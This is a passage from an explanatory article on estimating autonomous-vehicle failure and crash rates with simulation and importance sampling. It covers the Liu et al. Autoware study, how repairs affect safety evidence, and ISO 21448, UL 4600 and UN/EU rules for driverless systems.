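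In this example, a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the failure probability by about 10%. To know the standard deviation to within 1%, the engineers need about 5,000 recorded gusts, assuming the gusts follow a bell curve. The probabilities of rarer failures are even more sensitive to such errors. If the van failed only for gusts above 5, and the true standard deviation were 1.2 instead of the assumed 1, the estimate would be 54 times too low. Splitting can estimate such small probabilities with few simulations, but the engineers still need enough wind data to justify relying on the estimates.

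This mistake can leave the repair priorities unchanged, since mode A ranks first in both columns, but an error in the average gust would change them. If the wind on the bridge pushed the van left by half a unit on average, A and B would swap probabilities, and the engineers would repair the wrong side first.

The tester can check how much the failure probability depends on the disturbance model without running the simulator again, by weighting each sampled failure by the likelihood ratio of the new model to the old one. If the standard deviation of the gusts is 1.2 instead of 1, a gust of 3 gets a weight of 3.3 and a gust of −3.5 gets 5.4. The new failure probability is the old one multiplied by the average weight, and with 100 independent failures the reweighting adds an error of only about 5%. In many dimensions, the weights again become too uneven. If the standard deviations of all 96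 variables in the earlier driving problem were 20% larger, 30,000 ordinary samples would be about as informative as one, so the tester would need a new run.

### A crash rate paired with a search for unknown failures

The engineers can consult records for wind, but for traffic they need a model of how people drive, including the rare mistakes that lead to crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one as part of a method for independent testers. The method combines a Behavioral Competency Test for known situations with a Driving Intelligence Test that estimates a crash rate and looks for failures nobody anticipated.

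The competency test, which resembles a driving test, describes each situation with a few variables. For a cut-in, they are the distance to the other vehicle and the difference in speed. The program rates each combination by how hard the car would have to brake compared with what human drivers do, and runs more tests where the risk is higher. The car runs each case three times and fails the whole competency if it collides even once.

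A car that passes every test case receives a certificate with a stated confidence, for example 95%. This figure rests on the assumption that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure around a passed case to zero. The confidence therefore reflects how much of the space the test cases cover, and a small region of failures between two test cases would not lower it.

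The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car into continuous traffic. The simulated drivers normally behave like recorded drivers, but at each moment any of them may overlook one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. A program runs the simulation repeatedly, adjusting the rates of different human errors until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

Crashes are still rare in this traffic, so the test uses importance sampling rather than sequential Monte Carlo. At each time step, the program scores each possible manoeuvre of every nearby vehicle by multiplying its probability by the probability that it would cause a crash. It then makes the highest-scoring vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and uses likelihood ratios to correct the crash rate for this change.

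The correction works only if every manoeuvre that could cause a crash still has some chance of being sampled. The text describes a mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour, which would ensure this, but the printed formula leaves out the natural part. The scores also come from a model of a human driver, used in place of the car under test. If the car has a weakness that no human driver shares, the scores don't steer the program towards it, so it appears only about as often as it would in ordinary traffic.

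### What the test found in Autoware

*Part II* of the study (2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. Autoware passed 6 of 14 competencies. In the worst one, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, 79% of cases ended in a collision.

About 3,500 laps in simulated traffic gave Autoware a crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, about a thousand times lower. Plain simulation would need about 33,000 miles to estimate Autoware's rate with a 10% error, but 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. Importance sampling therefore matters much more for safer cars than for Autoware.

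Liu and colleagues describe three problems that the traffic test revealed:

- When another car slightly encroached on its path in a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new route and sometimes got stuck.
- When it had the right of way, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path, which led to several crashes.
- It stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights.

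The developers fixed the first problem after receiving the report. The roundabout and intersection problems both leave the car stopped, so a safety margin based on distance to other vehicles might never reach zero. If the safety case claims that the car does not block traffic, the tester needs a second margin, such as the time left before a stop becomes unreasonably long.

The study gives these problems as examples, without estimating how probable each one is or how many others remain. It also describes fairly old software, since an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (May 2025), already reports the same number of laps and the same 936 hours of testing.

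### From Mcity to a real street

Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, within 3% of the rate in Michigan's crash records, which is encouraging for using the simulated crash rate in a safety case. But the researchers had tuned the simulated errors to crash statistics, so the agreement partly reflects that tuning. Data not used in the tuning, such as near misses or crashes in another city, would provide a stronger check. Even a perfect match for human drivers would not show how people react to a car that stops in a roundabout for no visible reason.

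The test leaves out sensor errors, which is a larger gap. It gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so the crash rate excludes any crash that would begin with the cameras missing a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding simulated sensor data. A safety case could use their crash rate as evidence about the planning software, but it would need separate evidence about perception.

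The operating conditions also limit the claim. The current edition of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines the operational design domain as the specific conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. Here, those conditions were daytime driving on city streets with a 30 mph limit, in sunny or cloudy weather. The result does not support any claim about rain or darkness, no matter how many laps the car completes.

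A company can also reduce risk by restricting the operating conditions, but the restriction has to cover conditions in which many failures occur. If the van stayed off the bridge whenever a gust above 4 in either direction was expected, it would avoid only 4% of its failures, because most occur just past the thresholds.

Physical tests can show whether a simulator is badly wrong. The researchers drove a Tesla through ten competency cases on the real track, and it passed them all, but they present the test only as a demonstration. If the cases were random draws, ten passes would still allow a failure probability of up to 26% at 95% confidence. A car running Autoware crashed into virtual vehicles on the same track, much as it had in simulation. Real and simulated results do not always agree closely. Before its repair, RADIUM's small-scale car failed in 25% of real runs, compared with 4.4% in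 simulation.

### Why a repaired system needs a new run

Claim 4 in the van's safety case is about the version that will drive, and most test results concern earlier versions. The failure probability after a repair has two parts:

P(new) = P(old) × (share of old failures that still fail) + (1 − P(old)) × (share of previously safe disturbances that now fail).

If 300 independent old failures all end safely when replayed, the rule of three limits the first part to about 1% of 0.00158, or 0.000016. The replay provides no data on the second part, which is multiplied by a factor close to 1.

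Suppose the engineers install a stronger steering motor. The van now stays in its lane in every gust that used to push it out, but it overcorrects for gusts between 2.7 and 2.9 and leaves the lane on the other side. The failure probability is now 0.00160, slightly higher than before.

Starting the sampler from the old failures would be almost as misleading, since they lie where the old version was weak. The new run has to begin with fresh draws from the disturbance model and compute every margin with the repaired software. Reusing the old draws would save planning but not simulation time, and the engineers may have tuned the repair to them. The old failures are still worth replaying first, because replaying them takes little time and any that still fails proves the repair incomplete.

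Liu and colleagues report that the Autoware developers' fix resolved the roundabout problem, but they give only one crash rate, not separate rates for before and after the fix. A safety case for the repaired version would need the crash rate after the fix.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask for

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. Under its predecessor, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), engineers should make the unknown hazardous area as small as possible with an acceptable level of effort. Once they discover such a scenario, it joins the known hazardous ones, and they improve the system or restrict its use. They must then argue that the remaining unknown area is small enough, and may rely on industry best practice, systematic analysis or dedicated experiments. When they search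 for unknown triggers, they should set a target with a stated statistical confidence.

The 2022 edition replaced this document and extended it to all levels of driving automation. It has a separate clause on unknown scenarios and requires an evaluation of the remaining risk from those that are hazardous. ISO also distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target. The criterion describes tolerable risk, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres. The target is a test result that can show the criterion is met, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

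Both uses of sampling fit this scheme. Finding a new failure moves it from unknown to known, and an upper bound from independent simulations can serve as a validation target. The standard's scope, definitions and clause headings do not name sequential Monte Carlo or any other algorithm. The draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), includes guidance annexes on sampling scenarios and reducing validation testing. The 2019 document stated that its list of methods was incomplete and allowed equivalent ones.

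UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, covers the safety case as a whole. Liu and colleagues say it provides methods for assessing that case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites Koopman's guide to the standard, which, according to its title, explains what to include in an autonomous vehicle safety case. Neither description mentions a required sampling method.

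### UN and EU rules in late 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarizes the proposal for No. 26, manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The same source reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

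Simulation results count as evidence, but the manufacturer has to justify relying on the simulator. A proposed amendment from 10 June, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. Draft UN guidance from May 2026 covers ways to assess a simulation's credibility but adds no obligations, and the forum has a guidance document on its agenda for November. In a separate discussion about replacing physical tests with virtual ones, delegates have not yet agreed on credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

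In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Foretellix, which sells testing software, interprets Regulation No. 185 as requiring evidence of coverage from January 2027. This interpretation would favour the company's own products. If it is correct, a list of sampled failures would not be enough, because the manufacturer would also have to show which conditions the tests had covered.

The EU has had approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, such systems are too complex to judge by performance tests alone. Manufacturers can use simulation results under these rules if they show that their simulation toolchain is credible.

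Sequential Monte Carlo does not appear in any of these descriptions. When rules prioritize the safety case over fixed test methods, the manufacturer chooses the sampler and must justify that choice.

### Objections to risk figures from simulation

Engineers can seldom validate a simulator in the conditions where crashes happen, because those conditions are too rare to record. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) treats how evidence can extend beyond the conditions in which engineers compared simulation with reality as an open research question. The survey separates evidence that a test campaign can find failures from evidence that it can estimate risk on the road. An imperfect simulator can still provide the first kind, since engineers can investigate each failure individually. According to the survey, the second kind also requires an argument about how the campaign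 chose its samples.

To show with 95% confidence from real driving alone that a car crashes no more often than a human driver (3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile), the company would need to drive a million miles without a crash. The count would restart after every repair. Showing the same for severe crashes would take more miles because they are rarer.

Shorter road tests can still check the simulator against common events. If the simulator predicts one hard braking manoeuvre every 100 miles, 10,000 miles of driving should produce about 100, enough to confirm the rate to within roughly 10%. Agreement on hard braking makes the simulator more credible in ordinary traffic, but is much weaker evidence that it models crashes accurately.

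A manufacturer might also tune its software to the simulator. Liu and colleagues reply that memorising the test would be useless because their traffic changes at random on every lap. A company could still train on the same traffic model until the car handles simulated drivers better than real ones. An independent tester could reduce this problem by keeping part of the model secret.

A safety case can avoid suggesting false precision by reporting how the failure probability changes across all plausible disturbance models, instead of giving a single number. For the van, standard deviations from 1 to 1.2 give failure probabilities from 0.00158 to 0.00798. The van meets the company's limit of 0.002 only if the true standard deviation is below about 1.02. The company should therefore spend its next budget on measuring the wind on the bridge rather than on more simulations.
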